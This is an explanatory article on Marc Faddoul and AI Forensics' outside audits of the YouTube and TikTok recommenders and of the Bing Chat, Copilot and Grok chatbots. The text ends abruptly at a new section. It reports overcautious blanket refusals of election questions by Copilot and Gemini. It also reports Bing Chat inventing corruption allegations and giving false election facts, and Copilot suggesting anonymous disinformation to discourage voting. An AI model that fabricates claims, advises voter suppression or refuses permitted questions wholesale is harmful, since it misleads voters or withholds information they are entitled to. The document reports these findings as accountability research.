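# Marc Faddoul and AI Forensics: audits of recommender algorithms and chatbots

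## Who is Marc Faddoul, and how does AI Forensics audit systems it has no access to?

Marc Faddoul is a technologist and AI researcher who directs AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates the algorithms of large online platforms and chatbots. He specialises in recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what a platform shows a user next, and in auditing them from outside, which means testing them through what users can see, without the company's code or internal data. Faddoul worked on an outside audit of YouTube while at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Forensics has since run or joined audits of TikTok, Amazon, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

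### From designing algorithms to auditing them

Faddoul studied data science in France before going to Berkeley. The fullest list of his degrees, in Expert Institute's expert-witness directory entry *Mr. Marc Faddoul, MS*, gives a bachelor's from Télécom SudParis, a master's in data science from EURECOM, and a master's in policy and technology from Berkeley. The directory lists AI Forensics under the United Kingdom, while *OSINT Pulse January 2026* (Puzhakkal, 2026) places it in Paris, so the directory's details deserve some caution. Nordiske Mediedager's conference biography, *Marc Faddoul*, lists his industry work at Facebook AI and two start-ups, Bloom and Jalgos, without dates.

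The bibliography dblp lists four papers by Faddoul from Berkeley, dated 2019 and 2020. Faddoul wrote one alone, on what makes Facebook users engage with news articles. The other three, written with co-authors, cover a tool that scores the risk defendants pose before trial, the reach of COVID-19 misinformation, and YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos. Also at Berkeley, Faddoul argued in *COVID 19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* that software can help enforce some platform rules at scale but misses nuance and context, and that platforms should open moderation to wider participation.

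Faddoul then became co-director of Tracking Exposed, the collective that turned into AI Forensics. He now also advises regulators. IMS Luxembourg's biography, *Marc Faddoul*, mentions his work with expert committees of the European Commission and the French media regulator ARCOM, and his testimony to the French Senate and the European Parliament.

### Tracking Exposed, 2016 to 2023

Claudio Agosti (2023) recounts in *Tracking Exposed Evolution* how he founded the project in 2016. He had been a privacy activist since 2000, at first worried mostly about governments and later about companies. He believed that algorithms were in effect social policies and that the public should be able to inspect them.

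The collective began with a browser extension that copied what Facebook put in volunteers' feeds and sent it to the researchers. Tracking Exposed describes this as the first data donation project in the world. Facebook tried to block the copying, but the developers kept the tool running for five years. They adapted it for YouTube in 2018, PornHub and Amazon in 2019, and TikTok in 2020, and published the code as free software. According to Tracking Exposed, the Amazon version began as a collaboration with the Italian state broadcaster RAI.

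For the first two years, the work relied mostly on volunteers and small grants. A European Research Council grant in 2018 let Agosti, then a research associate at the University of Amsterdam, pay a team and plan eighteen months ahead. From 2019, the collective also held week-long courses, which trained about 250 researchers.

The collective kept gathering evidence, but the platforms didn't change. Agosti says it then spent two years on lawsuits, with money from the Digital Freedom Fund, but got no conclusive result because by the time the team had documented a violation for a court, the platform had changed and was committing a new one. Next it tried building alternatives, and around this time Faddoul joined. YouChoose.ai worked on YouTube itself, without YouTube's permission, and replaced the site's recommendations with videos that the creators had picked. It succeeded as a proof of concept,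 but getting it to ordinary users would have taken product marketing, which nobody in the group was good at.

Press coverage did seem to work. In 2022 the team published three reports on TikTok's conduct in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Major newspapers covered them, and six US senators wrote to TikTok's chief executive. Agosti concludes that press attention drove more change than anything else the collective had tried. He is a founder judging his own project, and his conclusion rests more on the order of events than on any comparison, but it shaped the successor organisation.

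AI Forensics, the successor to Tracking Exposed, gives 2021 as its founding year and names Agosti, Faddoul and Salvatore Romano as founders, but the name came later. Tracking Exposed refocused in 2021, wound up at the start of 2023 and completed the change in May of that year. Agosti says the collective had been doing too many things in a field that had meanwhile split into specialisms. AI Forensics kept the auditing, a separate campaign took over the legal action against PornHub, and a spin-off group took on the work with unions of delivery riders. Faddoul has not entirely given up on alternatives, and also lists himself with Free Our Feeds, which works to expand the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky.

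### Size, mission and money

AI Forensics lists a team of fourteen, including Faddoul as director, Romano as head of research and Agosti as an adviser. It aims to make algorithms "accountable, adjustable and avoidable" by giving evidence to the people who can act on it. Its *Report March 2025* (2025) identifies these people as journalists, researchers, regulators and lawmakers.

AI Forensics gets most of its money from foundations. In his letter opening the organisation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), Faddoul writes that its largest funder had suddenly changed its model, and that Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight Foundation filled the resulting gap in the budget. The budget still grew by 50% that year, with 82% coming from philanthropy and grants and 18% from contracts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, January 2026) lists the same three foundations as core funders. Foundation money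 keeps the auditors independent of the companies they audit, but it makes them depend on a few donors whose plans can change, as happened in 2023.

The Grok report's credits list Paul Bouchaud, a researcher on the team, for both the research and the writing, and do not mention Faddoul.

### What a recommender system optimises, and why its code would not be enough

A recommender system works by prediction. When someone opens an app or finishes a video, the software narrows a huge stock of items to a shortlist and estimates how this user would respond to each one. It then combines the estimates into a score and puts the highest scores on top. A much simplified version looks like this:

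score = a × P(click) + b × expected minutes watched + c × P(share)

P stands for probability, and the company chooses the weights a, b and c. A service funded by advertising has good reason to choose weights that keep people watching. The formula doesn't account for whether a video is true or good for the person watching it, so a company that cares about those things has to add a term or a filter. Personalisation means adjusting the estimates to one user's past behaviour.

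If a company published its code, anyone could read the formula, but the probabilities come from a model that the company has fitted to enormous records of user behaviour. Nobody can tell from the code what that model will recommend to a fifteen-year-old in Nairobi, because the recommendations depend on the fitted model, what the teenager has watched before and which videos are available that day. Even an engineer inside the company would have to run the system to find out. Outsiders usually don't have the code, so they start by observing what the system recommends.

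The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms and search engines, provides for some official access to company data. AI Forensics uses it only occasionally, because official interfaces leave out the data points that would show how recommendations behave. The data may also be unreliable. YouTube's official interface used to report recommendations, but when Tracking Exposed compared them with the ones on users' screens, few matched, Agosti writes. He adds that researchers who rely on company data tend to study a platform's users rather than the platform itself.

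### Emulated users

An emulated user, also called a sock puppet, is an automated browser or account that behaves like a user so that researchers can record what the system shows it. At AI Forensics, researchers set the experiment's conditions, schedule and apparent location, and the software does the clicking and record-keeping. Since 2023 the software has also been able to imitate mobile devices, which matters because most of the platforms the group studies are designed primarily for phones and often behave differently on them.

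This method isolates causes better than any other outside method because researchers control how the accounts behave. They can create two accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether they linger on sad videos, and repeat the run until chance is an unlikely explanation. If the feeds then diverge, the lingering caused the difference.

A platform may not show an emulated user what it shows real people, especially if the emulated user has no account. Suppose a platform ranks three videos purely by expected minutes watched. One user, Lena, has had an account for six years and has finished dozens of videos about faked Moon landings.

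| Video | Expected minutes, logged-out visitor | Expected minutes, Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 4 | 1 |
| Cooking lesson | 3 | 2 |
| "The Moon landing was staged" | 1.45 | 9.5 |

The platform has almost no data on a logged-out visitor, so it falls back on averages. Out of ten typical viewers, one watches all ten minutes of the Moon video and nine leave after thirty seconds, for an average of 1.45 minutes. An emulated user without an account therefore sees the Moon video in last place, however often the auditors repeat the test, while Lena sees it in first place. The test can also be wrong in the other direction, since football tops the logged-out feed and comes last in hers.

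YouTube made a version of this objection to the audit Faddoul worked on at Berkeley, which used logged-out browsing. According to the News Literacy Project, YouTube spokesperson Farshad Shadloo complained that such results do not represent what users actually experience. Faddoul and his co-authors had noted that people who already watch conspiracy videos will see a higher proportion of them. Without users' viewing histories, logged-out data cannot show whether the audit overstated or understated the proportion that users actually see.

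Auditors can give an emulated user a history by having it watch things first, which helps, but a few hours of scripted viewing is a poor substitute for Lena's six years of viewing. Agosti recalls that his team could also run only as many accounts as it could manage "without losing our minds". He found that the method would not work on the mobile apps that assign jobs to delivery riders, so the project surveyed the riders instead.

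Logged-out viewing is still useful for studying what a platform shows by default. AI Forensics built the TikTok Global Observatory, a tool that compares what TikTok offers visitors without accounts across almost 200 countries and territories. Every visitor starts with no viewing history, so differences between countries are easier to see.

### Data from real users

With data donation, volunteers install a browser extension that records what the platform shows them, so the auditors get feeds shaped by real people's lives and histories.

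They lose control in exchange. If Lena's feed is full of Moon hoaxes, the platform may have led her there or she may have gone looking, and nobody can tell which from a record of the feed alone. The volunteers also probably differ from other users, since they chose to install a tool from digital-rights activists. Agosti names recruitment as one of the limits on all of his collective's work. Privacy is another problem, because a person's feed reveals a lot about them. Before data scientists in Berlin analysed a full year of the Facebook data, they carried out a privacy assessment and agreed on rules to minimise the data they used and keep it confidential.

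One experiment on PornHub combined the two approaches. Tracking Exposed recruited about a hundred volunteers through Reddit and asked them all to follow the same sequence of actions in their own browsers. Because the actions were the same, differences in the recommendations had fewer possible explanations.

### Scripted questions to a chatbot

Auditors study a chatbot by writing questions and recording its answers, because it has no feed to record. For their Bing Chat study, AI Forensics and the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch used automated browsers to send the chatbot election questions from several locations in Switzerland and Germany. Software extracted the main text of each answer, and the two teams assessed the answers with a network of experts on the local context. The set-up excluded personalisation, so the researchers could compare answers over time.

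This gives an error rate for a known set of questions, and anyone can check the judgements against the facts. But the rate depends on how hard the questions are, and the auditors cannot see what real users ask or how often. They also cannot tell from outside whether a wrong answer came from a bad source or from the chatbot misreporting a good one. Because the company can change the model at any time, a result describes only the weeks when the browsers were running.

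### Samples of public output

Some systems work in public, so auditors can study them without posing as users. On X, users can call on Grok in a reply, and it responds publicly. Bouchaud collected public posts that mentioned Grok and images it had generated for users, without filtering for content, and used other AI models to sort them.

The requests here are real, unlike scripted ones, and so is any harm that follows from them. But the sample excludes private conversations with the same chatbot and posts deleted before the collection. A set of generated images also includes only requests that succeeded, so it can show what share of the output is of a certain kind but not how often the chatbot refused. Bouchaud similarly cautions that the analysis is not exhaustive and that its conclusions don't extend beyond the data collected.

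## What did the audits of YouTube and TikTok recommendations find?

In January 2019, YouTube promised to recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, and gave flat-Earth claims, miracle cures and falsehoods about the 9/11 attacks as examples. In June it announced that viewing time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by over 50%, and in December it said the drop was 70%. YouTube did not share the underlying data, so nobody outside the company could confirm the figures, as Wired noted in *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*.

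Faddoul could check because he, Guillaume Chaslot of the Mozilla Foundation and the Berkeley professor Hany Farid had data on YouTube's recommendations going back to October 2018, three months before the promise. According to The Markup, Chaslot had found on the eve of the 2016 US presidential election that more than 80% of the videos YouTube recommended favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for Trump or Clinton. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid published their results in March 2020 as *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*.

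### What YouTube suggested after the news

The study covers "watch next", the recommender system that picks what plays after the current video when auto-play is on. The team's software sent requests from US IP addresses without logging in or keeping cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history to base its recommendations on.

To choose starting points, the team took 250 of the most popular English-language channels, looked at the first 20 suggestions after each channel's latest video, and added the new channel that came up most often. They repeated this until they had 12,000 channels. A clustering program picked out 1,103 that covered news and information, and the team added 43 by hand. Some channels later closed or stopped posting, which left 1,080.

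Every day until February 2020, the software collected the first 20 suggestions after each channel's latest video. The team analysed the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, and more than 8 million recommendations in total. The results therefore cover YouTube's most common suggestions to someone who has just watched the news, a small part of what it recommends.

### Spotting a conspiracy video by its comments

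There were too many videos to watch, so the team trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 ordinary ones. They looked for conspiracy videos whose main claim explained events as secret plots, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information and could not be proved false. For each new video, the classifier combined four inputs into a score between 0 and 1.

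| Input | What the classifier uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Wording of the 200 top comments | 52% |
| Snippet | Title, description and tags | 22% |
| Transcript | Words spoken in the video | 14% |
| Tone of the comments | Ratings for toxicity, threats, incoherence and similar traits | 12% |

The two inputs based on comments make up 64% of the weight, so the classifier relies mostly on what viewers write. This works because people who believe conspiracy theories have a recognisable vocabulary. For example, the word "they" in the comments was one of the best signs of a conspiracy video. But a video that debunks a conspiracy theory can attract comments with the same vocabulary, and Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier sometimes misclassifies these videos.

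They tested it on 340 new videos that they had labelled by hand. With the cut-off at 0.5, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial by the human labels (precision), and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones (recall). These percentages would be different on YouTube, because the team chose test videos evenly across the range of scores, while most real recommendations presumably score low. More importantly for the study, the scores worked as probabilities. About 70% of videos with a score of 0.7 were conspiratorial.

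The team used this property to estimate how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos. Instead of counting flagged videos, they added up the scores:

estimated share = sum of all scores above 0.5 ÷ number of recommendations

Suppose that out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 go to a video scored 0.8, 30 to one scored 0.6 and 40 to one scored 0.4, and the rest go to videos with scores near zero. The first video contributes 50 × 0.8 = 40 and the second 30 × 0.6 = 18. The third contributes nothing because its score is below the cut-off. The estimate is (40 + 18) / 1,000 = 5.8%. Including the third video would add 16 and raise the estimate to 7.4%. The cut-off therefore makes the published figures conservative, provided the hand labels are sound. The paper acknowledges that those labels are partly subjective, since many conspiracy videos mix facts with inventions.

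### A fall and a partial rebound

At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share declined after YouTube's promise, most steadily from April 2019, and briefly fell to 3% at the start of June.

The team also calculated a rate that weighted each suggestion by the views of the video it followed, since suggestions after popular videos reach more people. This weighted rate peaked at about 6%, fell to its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose again. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's promise.

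That figure is much worse than YouTube's 70%, but both could be right because they measure different things. YouTube counted the time people spent watching, while the team counted what YouTube recommended to a visitor with no history. Both figures start from January 2019, just after a boom in conspiracy recommendations, which makes any later fall look larger.

The team offers three possible reasons for the rebound. Creators may have learned to get around the filter, YouTube may have replaced human moderators with software, or it may have relaxed its rules because people were watching less. The data aren't sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

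The team found few recommendations for flat-Earth, miracle-cure or 9/11 videos, the three examples that YouTube had named, and none for conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many. But YouTube kept recommending videos about alien-built pyramids, the end of the world and QAnon, the theory that an anonymous insider is exposing a secret cabal in the US government. The team concluded that YouTube could detect conspiracy videos well and was choosing which ones to demote. This is a good argument, because the team used the same method on the same days for the topics that had nearly disappeared and the ones that were still thriving.

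The recommended channels also changed. Before April 2019, ten channels, including David Icke's, accounted for more than 20% of all conspiracy recommendations. Afterwards they accounted for less than 0.5%. The share from five others (Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool) rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and his co-authors suspect that YouTube had put such channels on a list of trusted sources and that their borderline videos benefited, but they have no direct evidence of a list. Since Fox News and Science Channel are among the five, it would also be worth checking how many of these videos were themselves conspiratorial and how many only had conspiratorial comments.

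### Filter bubble or rabbit hole?

Faddoul and colleagues also found that the higher the starting video's conspiracy score, the larger the share of conspiracy videos among the suggestions that followed. The effect was strongest between October 2018 and January 2019 and weakened as the overall rate fell. There was no viewing history, so YouTube's suggestions were based on the current video alone.

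This is a filter bubble, in which the recommender system keeps offering more of what a person has just watched. People often confuse it with the "rabbit hole", the claim that recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to steadily more extreme ones. The study gives little support to that claim. The paper accepts that, overall, YouTube no longer recommended videos more conspiratorial than the one before, but it still insists that radicalisation on YouTube is real for a minority and that averages hide it. That may be true, but the study can't show it because it covered only visitors without viewing histories.

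YouTube's objection to logged-out results casts serious doubt on the 10% and 3% figures, which could be far off for any actual person. It casts less doubt on the trend, because the team used the same method throughout and something on YouTube evidently changed. But the team acknowledges that personalised recommendations may have changed at a different pace.

The press treated the decline as real. Nicas (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?* that YouTube was recommending conspiracy theories far less than a year earlier, though progress had been uneven. Wired treated the study as outside evidence that YouTube's changes had worked, and credited the study to "Farid and his team", although Faddoul is the first author.

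In February 2021, the ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, found that YouTube was much more likely to show extremist videos to people who had already watched some, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*. YouTube spokesman Alex Joseph welcomed more research and repeated that views of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 70% in the US. The finding is consistent with a filter bubble, but it does not show how those people came to their first extremist video.

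Some of them may not have needed YouTube's recommendations. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) reports that links to YouTube videos are among the most shared on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. A change to "watch next" therefore affects only one of the ways people reach videos.

### Lookalikes on TikTok

Faddoul also raised the filter-bubble question about TikTok, though much less formally, in a Twitter thread (Faddoul, 2020). He described opening a new account, following one profile at a time and looking at whom TikTok suggested next. The suggestions resembled the person he had just followed in ethnicity, age, hairstyle and visible disability. He called this a face-based filter bubble.

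TikTok told BuzzFeed News that it could not replicate the results and that it didn't use appearance to suggest accounts. It said its suggestions came from collaborative filtering, which means that if many people who follow account A also follow account B, TikTok suggests B to anyone who follows A. That could produce the same pattern, because people who follow one hijab-wearing creator tend to follow others. Faddoul accepted this as possible, but told Vox's technology site Recode that he thought TikTok was more likely to be analysing profile pictures.

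Recode's reporters got similar results when they followed some of the same accounts. But when they followed other accounts at random, the suggested accounts often shared an interest, such as pets or Broadway musicals, and had no obvious physical resemblance, according to Vox's *There's something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020). This favours TikTok's explanation. Faddoul told BuzzFeed News that his test was "just anecdotal evidence", which is fair and much more cautious than his thread. His other point holds under either explanation. If the most followed creators are white and lead users to other white creators, everyone else will find it harder to get noticed.

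### Mental-health videos in teenagers' feeds

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) reports a much larger test of TikTok's "For You" feed, the personalised stream that users see when they open the app. The report credits AI Forensics and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute as technical partners, but its acknowledgements do not mention Faddoul.

The researchers set up 40 emulated users, all posing as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each watched the feed for just under an hour a day for ten days. The accounts never liked, searched or followed anything. Their only signal was to watch a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and the lists differed between four groups:

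- mental-health terms only (150 terms)
- the same terms at first, then from halfway only 64 terms that often went with depression or self-harm
- mental-health terms plus 480 general ones, such as comedy and travel
- general terms only

In the US accounts of the first two groups, mental-health videos first peaked between the fifth and eighth day, at 40% to 55% of the feed. Reviewers also sorted by hand a sample of 540 videos from these two groups in both countries. They judged 17% of the sampled videos from the first day potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth.

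Of the 147 videos classed as "potentially harmful", 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20 glamorised or trivialised these problems, or encouraged or planned self-harm or suicide. Amnesty argues that even the milder videos can do damage when they fill a vulnerable child's feed. That's plausible, and several of the young people it interviewed described something like it, but the experiment only examined feeds and did not measure anyone's health.

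Accounts in the third group, which rewatched both mental-health and general videos, saw almost no mental-health content. It made up less than 1% of the feed in the US and at most 1.4% in Kenya. Most real teenagers also have mixed interests. Three of the five US accounts that showed no interest in mental health got 2% to 4%, more than the accounts that showed some interest. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and Amnesty International says it had too few accounts for statistical tests. TikTok reduced the sample further by disabling nine of the Kenyan accounts before the experiment ended.

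When the second group switched to the narrower list of terms, the mental-health share of its feed fell in the US. Amnesty attributes this to four of the five accounts having almost nothing to rewatch, since under 1% of the videos recommended to them carried those terms. However, some of the most extreme videos had no revealing description, so the software would have scrolled past them.

A person can spot such videos, so the researchers also ran one account by hand for each of Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. These feeds narrowed much faster than in the automated test. After 20 minutes, 72% of the videos shown to the Kenyan account were about mental-health struggles, and the other two accounts reached nearly 60% even sooner. The researchers ran only one account per country and were looking for sad videos, but the results suggest that the automated test understated how quickly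 TikTok reacts.

TikTok replied in two letters, saying that it removes content promoting suicide or self-harm, limits how often videos about sadness or hopelessness appear together, and lets users reset their feeds. In the October letter, it disputed Amnesty's account of its data collection and advertising, but not the experiment's numbers. Two years later, Amnesty International investigated TikTok again with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). The researchers manually ran three accounts as French 13-year-olds, and Amnesty concluded that TikTok was still steering vulnerable children towards depressive and suicidal content.

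### What TikTok has to recommend

Two other investigations looked at which videos were available to recommend. Tracking Exposed published the earlier one, *TikTok content restriction in Russia* (Romano, Faddoul and three colleagues, 2022), three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine.

TikTok had announced that it was suspending new uploads in Russia because of a law against "fake news" about the army. The team used Russian internet addresses and found that TikTok had also hidden all videos from foreign accounts, including old ones. The accounts of the World Health Organization and the BBC, and TikTok's own main account, appeared empty, while that of the state broadcaster Russia Today remained visible. TikTok must have made the change itself, because its servers still returned each profile without its videos, whereas a government block would have cut the connection.

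The team estimated that 95% of TikTok's content had become unavailable in Russia, because about 5% of TikTok's users were there and the team assumed that the other 95% of content came from elsewhere. This is a rough guess about the catalogue and a poor guide to what Russians had been watching, since Russian content probably made up far more than 5% of that. The block on foreign content is well documented. The team also found accounts evading the upload ban to post pro-war videos, including one that had drawn over 6 million views with eight videos.

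A TikTok spokesperson declined to comment on the findings, according to a Wired report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pro-war propaganda continues to be shared on TikTok in Russia*. The Daily Dot reported that Tracking Exposed later found verified Russian accounts that had posted as recently as 25 July. TikTok was therefore enforcing its ban unevenly.

By 2025, AI Forensics was also studying the spread of AI-generated videos. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 TikTok search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Faddoul is not credited as an author on either report. AI-generated images or video appeared in 344 of 1,410 results, or 24%, and only about half of these carried a label. The team tested search because feeds depend heavily on each user's behaviour. They picked hashtags such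 as #trump and #pope partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, so the share across TikTok as a whole may well have been lower.

The follow-up, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), examined 354 accounts that post AI-generated material in bulk. The researchers found them by training a TikTok account to like such videos, which is sensible but can't show how common these accounts are. The accounts had 4.5 billion views between them. TikTok had applied its own AI label to 1.38% of their posts, and 55% of the posts had no AI label or disclosure of any kind. One account had reached 85 million views with 1,333 videos, including false news stories, before it disappeared in October 2025.

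The summary gives 43,798 posts for a single month, but according to the results section this is the total, and the month's figure was 9,898. *Anti-immigrant material among AI-generated content getting billions of views on TikTok*, a news article on the study, seems to have picked up the error, since it also put all 4.5 billion views in one month. The ten most viewed accounts had about 346 million views that month. "Agentic" is also a generous word for many of these accounts, since the active ones averaged about one post a day, which a person with a video generator could easily manage.

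TikTok has since disclosed that it hosts 1.3 billion videos labelled as AI-generated and announced a setting that lets users see fewer of them. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, a May 2026 estimate by Kapwing put the share at nearly 60% of the videos shown to new users, much higher than the quarter of search results that AI Forensics found. Kapwing sells video-editing software and has a commercial interest in human-made content, and its staff decided by eye what counted as slop.

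## What did the audits of Bing Chat and Grok find?

A chatbot writes its own answers, while YouTube and TikTok choose among videos that other people have uploaded, so the company behind a chatbot is more directly involved in any falsehood. In 2023 AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested the answers Microsoft's Bing Chat was giving voters.

Microsoft had launched Bing Chat that February and later renamed it Copilot. It searched the web with Bing, extracted passages from the pages it found, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to turn them into an answer with links.

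### Election questions for Bing Chat

The study covered the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later. Academics and local journalists helped write questions that a voter might type into a search engine, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the latest polls showed. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics published the results that December in *Generative AI and elections* (2023). Faddoul was one of seven contributors from AI Forensics.

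The team wrote 3,515 prompts in four languages, but Microsoft's defences against automated traffic kept interrupting the collection. Between 21 August and 2 October, the team got answers to 867 of the prompts. It asked many of them repeatedly and collected 5,759 conversations in total. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024) gives 3,433 prompts and 5,561 conversations for the same project. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results, which in both publications come from 1,374 conversations the team coded by hand.

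Thirteen coders sorted these answers into three groups. An answer counted as a factual error if it contained even one false or invented statement. An answer without errors counted as evasive if the chatbot refused to answer, changed the subject, challenged the question or warned that the information might be incomplete or out of date. The rest counted as accurate.

| Language | Coded answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
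|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The published text swaps the percentages for errors and accurate answers, giving 30% for errors and 31% for accurate answers. The counts by language show the mistake, since they add up to 420 errors, 538 evasive answers and 416 accurate ones.

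Bing Chat's error rate was lower in French than in German only because it evaded so many of the French questions. Excluding evasive answers, it was wrong 56% of the time in French, 57% in German and 28% in English. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics took the language gap as a sign that the chatbot worked mainly in English. They may be right, but the sample could exaggerate the gap. Romano and colleagues explain that when the team chose which answers to code, it favoured the German and French versions of the questions it had asked most often. The English answers therefore came from a different mix of questions.

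Most of the errors were plausible enough for a voter to miss. Bing Chat often named Hesse's former premier as the conservatives' lead candidate, although he had left politics more than a year earlier. It reported that a Bavarian party was losing support over an antisemitism scandal, when the party had risen in the polls. The chatbot got the lead candidates in Hesse right in 3 of 13 attempts and the latest Bavarian polls right in 3 of 12. In some cases the page it linked to had the correct figures, so the chatbot must have introduced the mistake when summarising it.

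Bing Chat also invented scandals. When the team asked why a Swiss member of parliament faced corruption allegations, it replied that the politician had allegedly taken money from a pharmaceutical lobby group that stood to gain from the legalisation of cannabis medicines. No such allegations existed. The answer linked to five websites, including the politician's own, according to Wired's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies*.

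This was a leading question, which a voter would probably ask only after hearing a rumour of corruption. That voter would have received a detailed story and a list of sources. Bing Chat could have challenged the premise, but the coders found only five answers in the whole sample that challenged the question in any way.

### How much weight the 31% can bear

The 31% error rate applies to one list of questions, in which some questions appear far more often than others. Nine of them account for 372 of the coded answers, or 27%. If Bing Chat's error rate on all the other questions were 25%, an error rate of 10% on these nine would make the overall rate 21%, and an error rate of 60% would make it 34%.

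By repeating questions, the team showed that Bing Chat could give the right candidates for Hesse one day and the wrong ones a week later, and that its answers to the daily questions hardly improved as the elections approached. But the repetition also makes the headline rate a poor guide to what voters saw.

The coding also raises some doubts. Most answers had a single coder, who consulted a second only when unsure, so there is no way to calculate how often two coders would have agreed. This matters more for judging whether an answer changed the subject than for identifying a wrong election date. The rules also counted a correct answer as evasive if it came with a warning. The coders found such warnings in 173 answers, so the true share of correct answers could be well above 30%.

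The team published its prompts and labels for anyone to check, and Wired got many of the same answers when it repeated the questions.

The team tested Bing Chat in its default "Balanced" mode. After seeing the first results, Microsoft advised people to use the "Precise" mode for sensitive topics. The study can't show whether that would have helped. Still, the default was the right mode to test, since most users probably never changed it and Microsoft kept it as the default even after giving this advice.

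### Microsoft's corrections

Shortly before the German elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the questions that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers and that Bing Chat now took its content from the top search results. About a month later, a researcher asked the six questions again by hand, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen.

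Some answers had improved. Bing Chat gave the right Bavarian poll figures twice and described the antisemitism scandal correctly. It had previously recommended four Telegram channels for news about the Swiss election, three of them extremist or leaning extremist. It now refused to recommend any, although it replied in English to a question asked in German.

Bing Chat still assigned Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons, and it still invented a corruption story in two out of three attempts. In the second round of tests, it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's failings as a source.

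Wired then asked for Telegram channels about "election integrity" in the United States, and the chatbot linked to a far-right group's list of channels that denied the 2020 result. Microsoft had apparently fixed the answers to particular questions but not the general problem. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told Wired that the company was still working on the tool for the 2024 elections and that users should check the linked sources.

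AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to solve the problem. Twenty questions asked after one month are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and tests the following year suggest it was too pessimistic.

### Teaching chatbots to refuse

In spring 2024, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked several chatbots for help with political campaigns. Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, suggested spreading deliberately false information through anonymous channels to discourage people from voting in the EU elections. Microsoft and Google responded with filters that replace answers to election questions with a stock refusal.

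*Chatbots*, which Faddoul co-wrote with Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, tested these filters in July 2024. They put 100 questions about the EU and US elections to Copilot in ten languages, twice each, and Copilot blocked about half of them. For the EU elections, it blocked 90% of the questions in English but only 28% in German. The questions in each language were translations of the same set, so a different mix of questions can't explain this gap.

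The team also tested Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT by hand, asking each 20 of the questions in five languages. Gemini blocked 98 of the 100 prompts. ChatGPT had no election filter, and one of its answers wrongly stated that voting in EU elections was not compulsory in any member state.

The summary's comparison of Gemini's 98% with Copilot's 50% is unfair to Copilot. When the team asked Copilot reworded versions of the same 20 questions, it blocked between 62% and 98% of them, depending on how the team referred to the election.

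In 2023, AI Forensics criticised Bing Chat for failing to answer simple questions about who was standing for election. A year later, it counted refusals as successes. A refusal can't mislead anyone, though it isn't much use either. The two positions are compatible if a chatbot is wrong a third of the time, but they become harder to reconcile as its answers improve.

Copilot's answers seemed to improve. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* covers 598,717 chatbot and model responses about three state elections in eastern Germany in September 2024. Copilot went from blocking about 35% of the questions to about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its first findings to Microsoft. Around 5% to 10% of the answers it still gave had clear factual errors. The drop in the error rate from 2023 is large, although the two rates are not directly comparable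 because the questions differed.

AlgorithmWatch could only test the other models through developer interfaces, which had weaker safeguards. GPT-4o was wrong about 14% of the time and Gemini between 45% and 60%. Google objected that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, where it blocked election questions (Marsh, 2024, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*). AlgorithmWatch agreed that ordinary users should not be affected.

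Microsoft also gave AlgorithmWatch some usage data, which outside auditors rarely get. In the four days around each election, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the election. If, for example, there were 3,000 and Copilot blocked 80% of them and got a tenth of the rest wrong, it would have given 60 wrong answers in a state with well over a million voters. Some of the people asking may have wanted only the results.

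### Chatbot accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Polistemics* (2026), a study of chatbots as sources of political information, reports that weekly use of generative AI to look things up has doubled in a year to 24%.

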